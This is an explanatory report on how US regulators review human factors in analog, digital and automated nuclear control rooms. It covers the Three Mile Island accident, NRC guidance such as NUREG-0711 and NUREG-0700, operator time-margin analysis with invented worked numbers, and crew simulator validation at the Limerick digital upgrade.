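# Human-factors validation of digital and AI-supported nuclear control rooms, and the review of changes to human actions

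## Why regulators review how operators work

Human factors engineering means designing equipment, tasks and workplaces to fit what people can perceive, decide and do. In nuclear power it is also part of licensing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, expects a company that wants to build a plant to show that operators can run it safely with the controls, displays, procedures and automation in the design. It expects similar evidence when the owner of a running plant makes certain changes to the control room or to what operators must do in an emergency. The evidence includes analysis on paper and trials in which working crews handle simulated accidents.

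### What a control-room crew does

A small crew staffs the control room around the clock. On most shifts, operators monitor temperatures, pressures, flows and water levels, adjust the reactor's power, line up pumps and valves for tests, and answer alarms. When something breaks, automatic systems usually act first, inserting the control rods that stop the chain reaction and starting emergency pumps. The crew then confirms that those systems worked, diagnoses the fault, follows written emergency procedures and does by hand whatever the automation failed to do. In the United States, each operator needs a personal license. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) describes the written examination and operating test that lead to one.

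All this work serves a few safety functions that keep radioactive material inside the plant. The crew and the machinery must control the nuclear reaction, carry heat away from the fuel and keep the barriers around the fuel intact. Removing heat is a particular difficulty because the fuel keeps producing it after the reactor shuts down. In the first moments after shutdown, radioactive decay still produces roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power, which is some 200 megawatts in a large plant.

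Designers protect these functions through defense in depth, which means using several independent barriers and safeguards so that no single failure causes a release. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel and its piping hold the tubes and the cooling water, and a containment building surrounds them all. Separate emergency systems back up the normal ones. The crew is another layer, but operators who misread the state of the plant can switch off other layers that are working properly.

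What operators can see depends on the human-system interface, meaning the alarms, displays, controls and job aids they use to run the plant. In an older, analog control room, each gauge, lamp and switch has a fixed place on a long panel. Operators learn the layout by position, take in much of the plant at a glance, and notice when a colleague reaches for a particular switch. A digital control room puts the same information on a few screens, where operators page through displays to find readings and press on-screen buttons called soft controls. Software can combine readings, sort alarms, step through a procedure and run whole sequences by itself, which saves the crew much walking and mental arithmetic. But a reading may be on a page that nobody has open, and people who mostly supervise automation get less practice at taking over from it.

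Nuclear plants still need a crew as automation increases. In its *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the field's professional body, argues that even plants capable of fully automatic operation will depend on people to diagnose problems and manage a safe shutdown after events the designers did not foresee.

### Three Mile Island and the rule that followed

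The accident that made control rooms a regulatory subject began on March 28, 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The normal supply of water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to let off pressure, both as intended, but the valve then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A lamp on the panel showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close, and operators took this to mean that it had closed. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself. Operators saw a high level in a neighboring tank, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps that were keeping the fuel covered, and about half the core melted.

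The emergency pumps had worked as designed, but the crew, acting reasonably on what they could see, overrode them. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society counts inadequate training and poor attention to the display of information as direct causes, and its list of design failures includes similar alarms that operators could not easily tell apart. The NRC (1979) reached a similar view in the year of the accident. It concluded that design, training, experience and emergency procedures "may have directly influenced" what operators did and failed to do, and that several of these factors could be singled out as direct causes.

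In August 1979 the NRC hired the Essex Corporation to establish whether the control-room interface had influenced the Three Mile Island accident and whether its designers had followed any human-engineering methods. The firm also compared the control room with those of two other plants from the same period, because a fault common to a generation of plants would need a rule rather than a repair at one plant. The NRC analysis quoted the firm's judgment that written procedures had "not progressed out of the stone age".

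For plants already running or nearly built, the post-accident action plan that the NRC's *Task I.D* summarizes called for reviews of control-room design and a console that displays the plant's main safety parameters in one place. For future plants, the Commission wrote a regulation, 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(iii), that requires an applicant to submit a "control room design that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles" before committing to fabrication. An older NRC review document calls this the key regulation requiring human factors engineering in the design.

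The regulation is in Part 50, the traditional licensing route, in which a company first obtains a construction permit and later an operating license. Part 52 offers other routes, including a combined license and advance certification of a standard design. Paragraph 52.47(a)(8) extends the Three Mile Island requirements to applicants for design certification. A third framework, Part 53, became final in March 2026 and scales the human-factors review differently for new kinds of reactor.

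### From one phrase in a regulation to a review

The "state-of-the-art" requirement is not tied to the technology of 1982, as a list of approved dials would be. But it contains no number or test, so NRC staff use guidance to decide what the principles are and whether a given control room reflects them.

Only laws, NRC regulations, licenses and orders legally bind a company, according to the front matter of the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). That document is guidance, part of the NUREG series of staff and contractor reports, which are not binding by themselves. A company may therefore meet the regulation in some other way if it convinces the staff. Few have reason to, because the staff have already published what they will accept. A method from a NUREG does become enforceable if a license commits the owner to using it.

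Revision 3 of NUREG-0711, from November 2012, is still the current version. It divides the review into 12 elements in four phases. Reviewers work from the top down, starting with the plant's safety goals, then the functions that achieve them, then the tasks within those functions, and only then the alarms and switches. For example, the plant must still remove heat if the normal water supply fails. The designer may let automation start the backup pumps and leave the crew to start them by hand if the automation fails to. For that task, the crew needs a flow reading, an alarm and a control within reach, and reviewers can check whether the control room provides them.

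| Phase | Element | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Program management | A qualified design team with a plan and enough authority to carry it out |
| | Operating experience review | Lessons from problems in earlier, similar designs |
| | Functional requirements analysis and function allocation | What safety requires the plant to do, and whether people, automation or both do it |
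| | Task analysis | The tasks people must perform, and the information and controls each one needs |
| | Staffing and qualifications | Enough people with the right skills for those tasks |
| | Treatment of important human actions | The actions that matter most to safety, and a design that makes errors in them unlikely and recoverable |
| Design | Human-system interface design | A sound method for turning task needs into alarms, displays and controls |
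| | Procedure development | Procedures that are accurate, explicit and easy to use |
| | Training program development | Training that follows systematically from the job |
| Verification and validation | Human factors verification and validation | An interface that supplies what tasks need and follows guidelines, and crews who operate safely with it in tests |
| Implementation and operation | Design implementation | A finished plant that matches the accepted design |
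| | Human performance monitoring | Performance that stays acceptable over years of operation |

The tenth element includes the crew tests, called integrated system validation. A separate engineering standard, IEEE 2411, spreads such testing over several stages of a design. Applicants record mismatches between the design and task needs, guidelines or performance criteria as human engineering discrepancies, judge how important each one is, and correct the important ones.

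NUREG-0711 mostly covers the designer's process, so reviewers use NUREG-0700 for the details of the interface itself. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) is the fourth revision of NUREG-0700, dated January 2026. Its 15 sections cover topics including basic displays, analog controls, alarms, soft controls, computer-based procedures, automation, workstations and what happens when instruments degrade. Reviewers can check a finished screen against these guidelines, or check the designer's style guide, which sets the conventions for all the screens. The new Section 15 covers how the separate parts of an interface work together for a crew, including large shared displays. O'Hara and colleagues do not list the automation section among those updated, although automation is where control rooms are changing fastest.

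### How analysts put a number on operator error

The sixth element in the table requires a way to identify which human actions matter most. Probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often chains of failures would lead to an accident, provides part of the answer. Its best-known result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. The model accounts for human actions through the human error probability, the estimated chance that a human action fails when it is needed.

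A small example with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit. Say a plant loses its normal water supply once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year. Say the automatic start of the backup pumps fails once in a thousand demands. The crew must then start the pumps by hand in time, and analysts put the chance that they fail at one in a hundred. If all three failures together lead to core damage, this chain contributes

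0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one core-damage accident per million reactor-years. Analysts add up all such chains to get the core damage frequency. Now suppose the owner installs new screens, the manual start is three pages deep, and the error probability rises to five in a hundred. Nothing about the pumps has changed, yet this chain now contributes five times as much. If all the other chains add up to ten per million reactor-years, the plant's total goes from 11 to 15. The staff's method for reviewing changes to human actions, NUREG-1764, begins from calculations of this type.

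The inputs to this multiplication are hard to estimate. Plants run for decades without the emergency in question, so analysts infer human error probabilities from simulator sessions, data on other tasks, and judgment about time pressure, stress and the quality of displays. The last factor in the example could well be several times too high or too low. The model also leaves out any chain of failures that nobody thought of. These limits are a good reason to keep defense in depth even where the calculation suggests that one barrier is unnecessary.

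### What the rewrite of NRC rules has changed

These requirements are now part of a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations and guidance, which President Trump ordered on May 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14300. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and eighteen months for final rules, so the final rules are due by late November 2026. The two main reactor-licensing rules, which matter most for control rooms, were running later than that. On September 1, 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed their final versions for February 26 and March 31, 2027.

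As of early December 2026, the control-room requirement therefore appears unchanged, with NUREG-0711 and NUREG-0700 as the guidance under it. The final rules issued so far are consistent with this. The Sunset Rule of January 2026, which the NRC (2025) had proposed as a way to attach conditional expiry dates to certain regulations, amended many parts, including Parts 50 and 52. But the agency described a rule it finalized in October as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. That rule lets applicants reuse safety data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the agency added that the rule alters none of the underlying requirements an applicant must meet.

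The pending proposals could do more. The larger one, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, appeared in July 2026. It would amend section 50.34, which contains the control-room paragraph, to remove "overly-prescriptive wording" and language specific to water-cooled reactors. The NRC says the changes target the contents of construction-permit applications, and its list of major provisions does not include human factors or control-room design. Whether paragraph (f) keeps its exact wording depends on the final text.

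Another part of the same proposal affects operators more directly. It would change Section 50.59, which determines which changes an owner may make to a plant without asking the NRC first. One of the section's tests is whether a change brings a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood of an accident or malfunction. The NRC would let owners answer that with results from a probabilistic risk assessment, as long as the change also maintains defense in depth and safety margins. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* names core damage frequency among the measures an owner could use. The proposed paragraph sets no numerical limit. For the screens in the example above, the owner's own estimate of the human error probability, which is the least certain number in the calculation, could then help determine whether NRC staff see the change before the operators use it.

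The second proposal, from September, covers operators' licenses. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists more flexibility in licensing control-room staff among the proposal's aims.

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh defends the July package as a way to "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", and according to POWER he insists that the new routes are optional. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society wants to keep the existing human-factors rules as a minimum, listing 50.34(f) first, and to add new ones for small reactors that will run with few staff or remotely. That position is unsurprising because the society's members make their living from this work, but the Three Mile Island accident is a fair argument for it.

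The effect of a requirement as general as "state-of-the-art human factors principles" also depends on who applies it. The NRC is losing people faster than usual, and the White House budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. According to FedScoop, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them.

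## Which functions people keep, and which human actions safety depends on

Reviewers cannot judge a control room until they know what the plant relies on its operators to do. Three of the 12 elements in NUREG-0711 cover this. One is functional requirements analysis and function allocation, which defines what the plant must do and divides that work between people and automation. Another is task analysis, which works out the steps, information and time that people need for their share. The third is the treatment of important human actions, which identifies the actions that matter most to safety.

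Switching the source of emergency cooling water in a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, shows how these analyses fit together. If a pipe carrying reactor coolant breaks, emergency pumps inject water from a large storage tank outside the containment building. The water runs out through the break and collects in the sump, a pit at the bottom of containment. Before the tank runs empty, the pumps must switch to drawing from the sump, so that the same water circulates through the reactor again. If the switch comes too late, the pumps suck in air and may fail. If it comes too early, the sump does not yet hold enough water. Crews make the switch by hand at some plants, and at others automation does part or all of it.

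### From plant goals to operator tasks

Functional requirements analysis starts from two goals, protecting the public and generating power, and breaks each one down. In a sample branch from the NRC's NUREG-0711, protecting the public requires removing heat from the reactor. One process that removes heat is "feed and bleed", in which pumps push cool water in while a valve lets hot coolant out. That process needs the pressure relief system, which needs a particular relief valve, the kind that stuck open at Three Mile Island. At the top of the branch, designers have not yet named any equipment or said who will act. For the broken pipe, the function is to keep the reactor supplied with water, and recirculation from the sump is one way to do that.

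For each high-level function, the applicant also lists the signs that the function is needed, available, operating, achieving its purpose, and ready to stop. At Three Mile Island, the crew had no reading of the water level in the reactor, so they could not tell whether the emergency pumps were achieving their purpose or whether it was safe to stop them.

The next step is function allocation, in which designers assign functions to people or machines. They weigh how demanding each function is, what people and machines can do, how earlier plants handled it, what the regulations require, and what is feasible and affordable. Automation suits actions that must follow a pump failure within seconds, repeat constantly, or need very precise control, while people suit functions that need knowledge and judgment. The NRC also accepts that designers may give operators a job a machine would do just as well,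 to keep them involved so that they are not bored and understand the state of the plant if they have to step in.

The result is a level of automation for each function, with a recorded technical basis. NUREG-0711 has five levels, and the right-hand column of this table applies each one to the sump switchover.

| Level | Who does what | The sump switchover at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | People do everything | The crew opens the sump valves and closes the tank valves |
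| Shared operation | Automation does some parts and people do the rest | Automation opens the sump valves, and the crew realigns the remaining pumps |
| Operation by consent | Automation takes over when people direct it to, and they supervise it closely | An operator gives the command, and automation moves all the valves |
| Operation by exception | Automation runs by itself except in predefined situations that call for manual action | Automation makes the switch unless, say, the tank-level sensors disagree |
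| Fully automatic | Automation, or a passive physical process, does everything | Automation makes the switch with no action by the crew |

Real designs do not always fit into one row. In a 1997 notice, the NRC described a "semi-automatic" switchover that still left some steps to the crew. The system automatically opened the sump valves, started cooling water to the heat exchangers, connected the suction lines of the higher-pressure pumps, and closed the tank line once the sump valves were fully open.

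At every level of automation, the crew keeps some responsibility. The NRC expects an applicant's allocation of functions to include the operators' duty to monitor automatic functions, detect when these degrade or fail, and take manual control when necessary. The applicant then has to carry that duty through the rest of the design. Task analysis should cover monitoring the automation that matters to safety, recognizing its failure, and making the backup response. The interface description should set out the crew's responsibilities for overriding automatic systems, and the control room should let operators start safety systems manually. The applicant also considers the crew's duties together, because tasks that are manageable one at a time may interfere with each other. The NRC sets no general time limit for noticing that automation has failed, and it asks for proof that people can act quickly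 enough only when taking over counts as an important human action.

Task analysis covers the functions that function allocation has assigned to people. If the crew is assigned the sump switchover, for example, analysts establish that an operator needs an alarm at a certain tank level, a level reading of a certain precision, controls for each valve and confirmation that each valve has moved. Analysts first write out what people do, then estimate the time, number of people, workload and knowledge each task takes. They cover a sample of tasks across normal operation, shutdown and emergencies, plus every important human action. When the owner of an older plant replaces a panel, analysts also look at the notes and memory aids that operators have added to it, since these suggest that the old design did not fully meet their needs.

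### Two routes to an important human action

Analysts identify important human actions from the risk model or from the plant's accident analyses. They use the risk model to pick out actions that must succeed for the plant to meet its risk limits, or actions that carry the most risk. A later section explains the ranking measures.

The second route is deterministic. To get a license, a company must assume that certain accidents happen, however unlikely, and calculate whether the plant stays within its safety limits. Some of these calculations rely on an operator action, such as switching the pumps to the sump. The NRC treats every such credited action as important, even if the risk model ranks it low.

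The two routes can identify different actions. An action needed only after a very large pipe break may barely affect the core damage frequency because such breaks are so rare, but the accident analysis assumes the break happens and fails without the action. The risk model includes chains of several failures that the accident analysis does not assume, which can require actions such as the manual start of the backup pumps in the previous section's example. Using both routes helps catch actions that either one alone would miss, but it produces a longer list.

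Digital control systems add credited actions. A plant's protection system has several redundant channels, so that one broken part cannot disable it. If all the channels run the same software, one hidden defect could disable them all at once. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) tells reviewers what defenses to accept against such a common-cause failure. An applicant can rule the failure out by building in different technologies or by testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is practical only for simple devices. Otherwise the applicant can show that the consequences would be tolerable, make a risk-based argument, or supply a backup, which can be another control system or an operator.

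An operator counts as the backup only if the controls and displays for the action are unlikely to fail from the same defect as the digital system. The manual control should therefore connect to the plant downstream of the digital equipment that might fail, because an on-screen button that sends its command through the failed software would be useless. The equipment must also be within reach and work under accident conditions, and the applicant must show that people can do the job reliably. The NRC warns reviewers that a partial failure may be harder to handle than a total one. If one part of an emergency system starts and the displays wrongly show a full start, operators may take longer to work out what has happened than if nothing had started.

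The NRC first published the method for showing that people can do the job as Appendix 18-A to the Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff follow when reviewing license applications. It proposed the appendix in November 2009. According to the NRC notice that issued it in 2014, the comments included a request for more guidance on uncertainty in the estimated times. In December 2016, the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), Chapter 18 of the plan, replaced the appendix with an Attachment A that applies to credited manual actions of any kind. The index to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* shows no later revision of the chapter.

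### Time available and time required

Attachment A mainly requires the applicant to show that the time available for an action exceeds the time required by an adequate margin. The time available is how long the crew has before the action would come too late, which engineers calculate from the plant's physical response. The time required is how long the crew takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it.

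Engineers used to rely more on fixed intervals. Earlier editions of ANSI/ANS-58.8, the American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard on operator response times, set minimum intervals that a plant's design had to provide before the safety analysis could count on an operator. ANS offered these intervals as a basis for deciding whether an action could be manual or had to be automatic, but cautioned against treating them as the times operators actually take. The NRC accepts the standard's way of breaking a task into parts but warns that the intervals may be inaccurate for digital controls because they were validated on analog ones. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times for manual actions.

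The sump switchover makes a convenient worked example, again with invented numbers. Say the low-level alarm sounds when the tank still holds 120,000 gallons that the pumps can safely use, and the pumps draw 6,000 gallons a minute. The time available is

120,000 ÷ 6,000 = 20 minutes.

Analysts then add up the times for the crew's steps: one minute to acknowledge the alarm and confirm the level, two to find the place in the procedure, three to open the sump valves and check them, and three to realign the pumps and close off the tank. The time required is nine minutes.

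Nine is well under 20, but people make mistakes. One margin that the NRC accepts is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible error. Suppose the worst such error is leaving a sump valve shut, and that the crew needs six minutes to notice and correct it. Then

9 + 6 = 15 minutes,

and the action fits with five minutes to spare. Now suppose the owner replaces the panel with screens. The steps take 11 minutes because the operator has to page between displays, and the error is harder to spot, so recovery takes ten. The total is 21 minutes, and the action fails the test even though a crew that made no mistakes would finish with nine minutes left. The owner would have to improve the screens, find more time or automate the step.

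Reviewers also check the assumptions behind the estimates. The analysis can assume no more than the minimum crew that the license requires, unless the applicant shows how extra people would arrive in time and counts the time needed to call them in. It can rely only on alarms, displays and controls that would still work in the accident being analyzed. If part of the job is outside the control room, the estimate must allow for travel and conditions on the way. Where experts supply the times, the applicant should use a structured method that limits their bias.

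The NRC gives a gap of less than 30 minutes between time available and time required as a reason for a more focused review and for checking the estimate with at least two methods, such as a walkthrough and a trial on a partial simulator. In the example, the gap is 11 minutes. The people who check the estimate should not be the people who made it.

The last check before the action is accepted is a trial with real crews on a full simulator, and it has two criteria. The crews' average time must be no longer than the estimated time required, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available. Suppose three crews take 8, 9 and 13 minutes on the original panel. Even the slowest crew meets the second criterion, because 13 minutes plus the 6-minute margin is 19 minutes, which is less than the time available. But the trial fails because the average is 10 minutes and the estimate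 was 9. The extra minute matters because it shows that the analysis underestimated the time required, and the 6-minute margin came from the same analysis.

The weak point of the method is the single error. A skipped valve is easy to picture and fairly quick to correct, but a crew that misunderstands the accident can keep acting on the wrong diagnosis for a long time. At Three Mile Island, more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak. An error like that would use up any margin in the example. The definition of a credible error covers any plausible mistake, including a wrong diagnosis, but the applicant has to think of that error and estimate how long recovery would take.

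### What automating the switchover would buy

The alternative is to automate the switchover, and the NRC considered requiring that. Its *Automatic ECCS Switchover to Recirculation* examined the chance that an operator would fail to open the sump valves in the emergency core cooling system (ECCS). The study compared manual, semi-automatic and automatic designs using estimated human error rates. For the automated designs, it also had to include a failure that manual plants largely avoid, in which the automation makes the switch when it isn't needed. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had spurious actuations in 1980.

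The safety gain looked large. The NRC study behind the decision estimated that modifying the manual switchover would reduce core damage frequency by 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or 17 accidents per million reactor-years. That is more than the total for the whole plant in the previous section's invented example. The modification was harder to justify on cost. The study used a limit of $1,000 per person-rem avoided (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed), and gave the modification only about a 20 percent chance of meeting it if plants closed when their original licenses ran out. Under optimistic assumptions, the NRC put the chances for fuller automation at about 50 percent without license renewal and over 95 percent with it.

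In September 1995 the NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, agreed with the staff's proposed resolution (*Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue 24, "Automatic ECCS Switchover to Recirculation"*, 1995), and the NRC did not require plants to automate this switchover. Most US reactors have since renewed their licenses, so the case for automating turned out to be stronger than it looked at the time.

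Partial automation had its own problems. In the spring of 1997, an NRC inspection of the semi-automatic switchover at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey found problems with the way the storage tank drained down. The NRC described them in an industry notice about replacing automatic systems with operators. In another case in the notice, NRC staff concluded that operators could have introduced unanalyzed failures by omitting a step or doing something wrong, and the agency took enforcement action against the owner. Reviewers do not treat an operator as a simple replacement for a relay because an automatic system usually fails by not acting or by acting at the wrong time, while a person can also do something else entirely.

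### Should people and machines each do what they do best?

The NRC's guidance rests on the sensible idea that designers should give machines the work that needs speed and consistency, and give people the work that needs judgment or coping with surprises. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better, and engineers still call this the Fitts list. Accident records seem to strengthen the case for giving machines more of the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Role of Automation and Humans in Nuclear Power Plants* (1992) cites both risk analyses and operating experience for the view that human error is one of the main contributors to possible accidents.

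The objection to automation is that it changes the operator's task instead of removing it. An operator who used to switch the pumps to the sump now has to notice when the automation fails to switch them, or switches them while the sump is dry, and then correct the error by hand under pressure. This is harder than the original job, and it comes up too rarely for operators to get good at it.

Safety can depend on human actions even when equipment needs no operator. NRC staff give an example in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a review in *Energies*. Some new reactors cool themselves by natural circulation, in which warm water rises and cool water sinks without pumps. A maintenance worker who leaves a bypass valve closed could impair that cooling long before anyone needs it. The human contribution has moved from the control room to maintenance, so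 a test of control-room crews would not find it.

The reviewers narrowed 8,729 publications to 123, nearly all on levels of automation and most on how to keep people "in the loop". The papers overwhelmingly favored a moderate level of automation. The preferred levels were five and six on a widely used ten-point scale from 1978. At level five the machine acts once a person approves, and at level six it acts unless a person steps in within a set time. These are close to operation by consent and operation by exception in NUREG-0711. In NUREG-0711, however, designers define the exceptions in advance, while at level six the operator decides whether to intervene. Many of the papers argued against automating every task that machines could do, because operators lose their skills and their grasp of what the plant is doing.

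A count of papers is weaker evidence than trials with nuclear crews. The reviewers dropped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, including terms for topics as central as function allocation, and relied on other papers' reference lists to find what they had missed. They also left out research on driving. The warning about lost skill is still believable, because it appears in many industries and has an obvious cause. Some industries have found partial remedies. Airport security mixes training images into the real X-ray stream so that screeners keep looking for things they almost never see. Missile-defense crews train on an exact copy of a system they may never use in combat.

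The Fitts list and the objection to it conflict less than they seem to. The *Energies* review found few papers that used the list by name, but nearly all of those on keeping people in the loop still left the decisions to people. The review's explanation is that machines cannot yet exercise judgment. That reason gets weaker as machines improve, and the reviewers acknowledge that AI now matches or beats people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. The concern about skill grows as automation becomes more reliable, because operators practice less often and have less reason to check it. Better machines therefore undermine the list's original entries but strengthen the case for asking what the remaining human job will be like. A later section returns to this question for operators who rely too much on automated advice.

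The NRC already recognizes part of this in its guidance on crew size. Too much work makes performance "fragile", meaning that a crew may cope until one more thing goes wrong, while too little makes people inattentive, a particular risk in highly automated plants. Researchers most often favor letting the division of work change with conditions, so that automation takes over routine steps when the crew is busy and hands some back when it is not. All the papers in the review that dealt with keeping people in the loop favored this over a fixed allocation.

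It would be hard to license, though. Earlier NRC work, which the review summarizes, found the existing guidance good enough for reviewing how operators monitor such automation and detect its failures, but insufficient for judging the system's configuration, the conditions that trigger a change, and the operators' shifting roles. The time test in Attachment A would become more complicated because it depends on a documented sequence of operator actions. If the automation can hand a task to the crew partway through, analysts have to time the task from every point at which the crew might receive it.

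The technical basis for the NRC's allocation guidance still comes mainly from a literature review of the early 1980s. More than 39 percent of the newer papers that NRC staff reviewed offered only descriptive methods, which can label an allocation but can't be used to judge whether it is safe. Idaho National Laboratory's *Function Allocation* (2025) starts from the same problem and looks for techniques that would give designers more than a description of roles. The NRC is working on replacements. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (2026), by the NRC human-factors psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green, lists function allocation among the agency's continuing research, along with an update of its guidance on changes to important human actions. It describes modern allocation as a choice among people, automation, passive equipment and the reactor's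 own physics, in any combination. For reactors that need no operator action in an accident, most of the list of important human actions could disappear, and reviewers would then have to consider what people might do to make things worse.

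## How a control room is tested with real crews

Function allocation and task analysis describe what operators will have to do. Verification and validation, the tenth element of NUREG-0711, tests whether they can do it in the control room as designed. The applicant samples situations that the plant might face. For those situations, it checks that the interface contains what the tasks need (task support verification) and that each display and control follows design guidelines (design verification). Crews then handle the situations on a simulator (integrated system validation). Each step can add to the list of human engineering discrepancies.

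The NRC prefers this order and expects applicants to resolve the significant discrepancies from both verifications before the crew tests. Otherwise the tests would use up crews to find faults that someone could have found with a checklist.

The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania is going through this process now. Its owner, Constellation, is replacing the analog systems that shut down and cool its two reactors with a single digital protection system, which operators will use mainly through touchscreens. According to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*, the $167 million project will be the first large-scale upgrade to a digital safety system at an operating US plant. The NRC approved it on January 2, 2026, and explained its reasons in its safety evaluation, *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026).

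### Choosing the situations

A control room can hold thousands of displays and controls, and a plant can fail in more ways than anyone could rehearse. The applicant therefore uses a sample of situations that vary in the condition of the plant, the tasks people perform, and the circumstances that lead people to make errors.

The plant conditions tested range from startup, refueling and changes of power to accidents such as a broken steam line. The applicant also includes failures of the instruments and the interface, such as a dead sensor, a blank screen, or a software defect that disables the whole digital protection system during an accident. It adds some accidents from the risk model that are more severe than those the plant's license assumes.

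The tasks must include every important human action, along with any task that caused trouble at earlier plants. Some tasks should involve watching an automatic system that matters to safety. Some should follow written procedures closely, and others should require operators to go beyond them. In an NRC example of a task that goes beyond procedures, a steam generator tube breaks in a pressurized-water reactor, leaking radioactive reactor water into the steam side of the plant, where the radiation monitors have failed. Those monitors would normally show the main sign of this accident. Without them, operators see only slight shifts in pressure and water level, which could have other causes, so they have to reason from their knowledge of how the plant works.

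Circumstances that make people err include heavy workload, a sudden burst of activity after a quiet spell, a lull after long effort, night shifts, repetitive work, bad lighting, heat and noise. The applicant should also write some scenarios to induce a mistake, so testers can see whether the crew catches it and recovers.

One scenario can combine many of these features. Here is an invented one for the sump switchover. At four in the morning, a crew of the minimum size is running the plant at full power and has had little to do for hours. A coolant pipe breaks. The reactor shuts down, emergency pumps start drawing water from the storage tank, and more than a hundred alarms arrive within minutes. Then one of the tank's two level sensors sticks at 70 percent. The main screen shows the average of the two sensors, and the low-level alarm is set to sound when that average reaches 30 percent. Even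 when the tank is completely empty, the average is

(70 + 0) ÷ 2 = 35 percent,

so the alarm never sounds. An operator who opened the page for the individual sensors would see them drifting apart. The crew could also work out the true level from the pump flow, notice the water rising in the sump, or send a colleague to read a gauge at the tank. No step in the procedure tells them to do any of this. The scenario contains an accident and a failed sensor, an important human action, a software fault that operators must detect for themselves, a call to someone in the field, and a sudden jump in workload at the hour when people are least alert.

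The written plan for a scenario has to be exact enough for testers to run the scenario the same way each time. It gives the starting state of the plant, the trigger for each failure, the number of people on shift, the data to collect and the point at which the scenario ends. It also includes a script for telephone calls, because testers play the field operators, technicians and managers whom the crew might call. A tester who improvised an answer about a tank gauge, for example, could solve the problem for the crew.

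Applicants may not bias the sample toward scenarios that they expect to go well, that are easy to run on a simulator, or that follow "textbook" accidents for which the procedures fit neatly. Crews have drilled the textbook accidents so often that they would probably get through them even on a mediocre interface, so their success would reveal little about the design being tested.

At Limerick, the owner's experts started from 970 control room tasks, of which the upgrade affected 196. The team scored the affected tasks for difficulty, importance and frequency, and then put 89 of them into scenarios. A list of existing tasks would not include new work created by the digital system, so the experts looked for that separately. According to the NRC, they found one action that would change, the operators' response if a common defect disabled the new system.

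Hunton, Kovesdi and colleagues (2023) describe the resulting scenarios in *Limerick Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Human Factors Engineering Preliminary Validation Report*. The team made them harder than the plant's licensing analysis requires by adding several unlikely failures at once, as instructors do in training drills. They wanted to see whether operators could still carry out the important actions while other things were going wrong, which is a much stronger test than asking a crew to open the right valve in time when that is its only job.

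### Checking the interface before the crews arrive

Both verifications start from an inventory of every display and control that people need for the sampled scenarios, including the menus and buttons they use to move between screens. For each item, the applicant records its plant system and task, its range and precision, how people operate it and where it is, and includes photographs or copies of the screens. Someone then compares the inventory with the actual interface so that the verifications don't rely on outdated drawings.

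In task support verification, the applicant compares the inventory with the results of the task analysis. Discrepancies include missing controls and readings that lack the range or precision a task needs. Items that no task needs are also discrepancies, because they make useful items harder to find. Before removing an item that appears useless, the applicant should check whether the task analysis overlooked a task that needs it.

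In design verification, the applicant compares each item with human-factors guidelines for features such as lettering, color, labels and layout. The guidelines come from the applicant's own style guide, if the NRC has reviewed it, or from NUREG-0700. An item is acceptable only if every instance of it complies fully, and a formatting fault on one display is a reason to check others for it.

Guidelines change during a long project. Limerick's style guide drew on the second revision of NUREG-0700, NRC staff compared parts of the guide with the third, and O'Hara and colleagues published the fourth in the month the upgrade was approved. The later revisions matter less than they otherwise would because the NRC defines "state-of-the-art" principles as those that practitioners accept when the designers prepare a plan or product.

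An interface can pass both task support verification and design verification and still fail when a crew uses it. For example, an on-screen version of the sump switchover passes task support verification if it has every alarm, reading and control that the task analysis called for, with the right range and precision. It passes design verification if the labels are legible, the colors are consistent and the buttons are big enough to touch accurately.

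A crew test might simulate a pipe break. The tank's low-level alarm appears, correctly worded, in a list with 150 others, and an operator acknowledges it without taking it in. A few minutes later someone notices the level, and the operator starts on the valves. The tank level and the valve controls are on different pages of the same screen. Halfway through, the supervisor asks for the containment pressure, which is on a third page. The operator finds it, returns to the valves, repeats one step and skips another, and the pumps lose their water supply. Each page was fine by itself. The problem arose because one operator had to attend to the alarms, the pages, the procedure and the supervisor's question at once, and only a crew test combines those demands.

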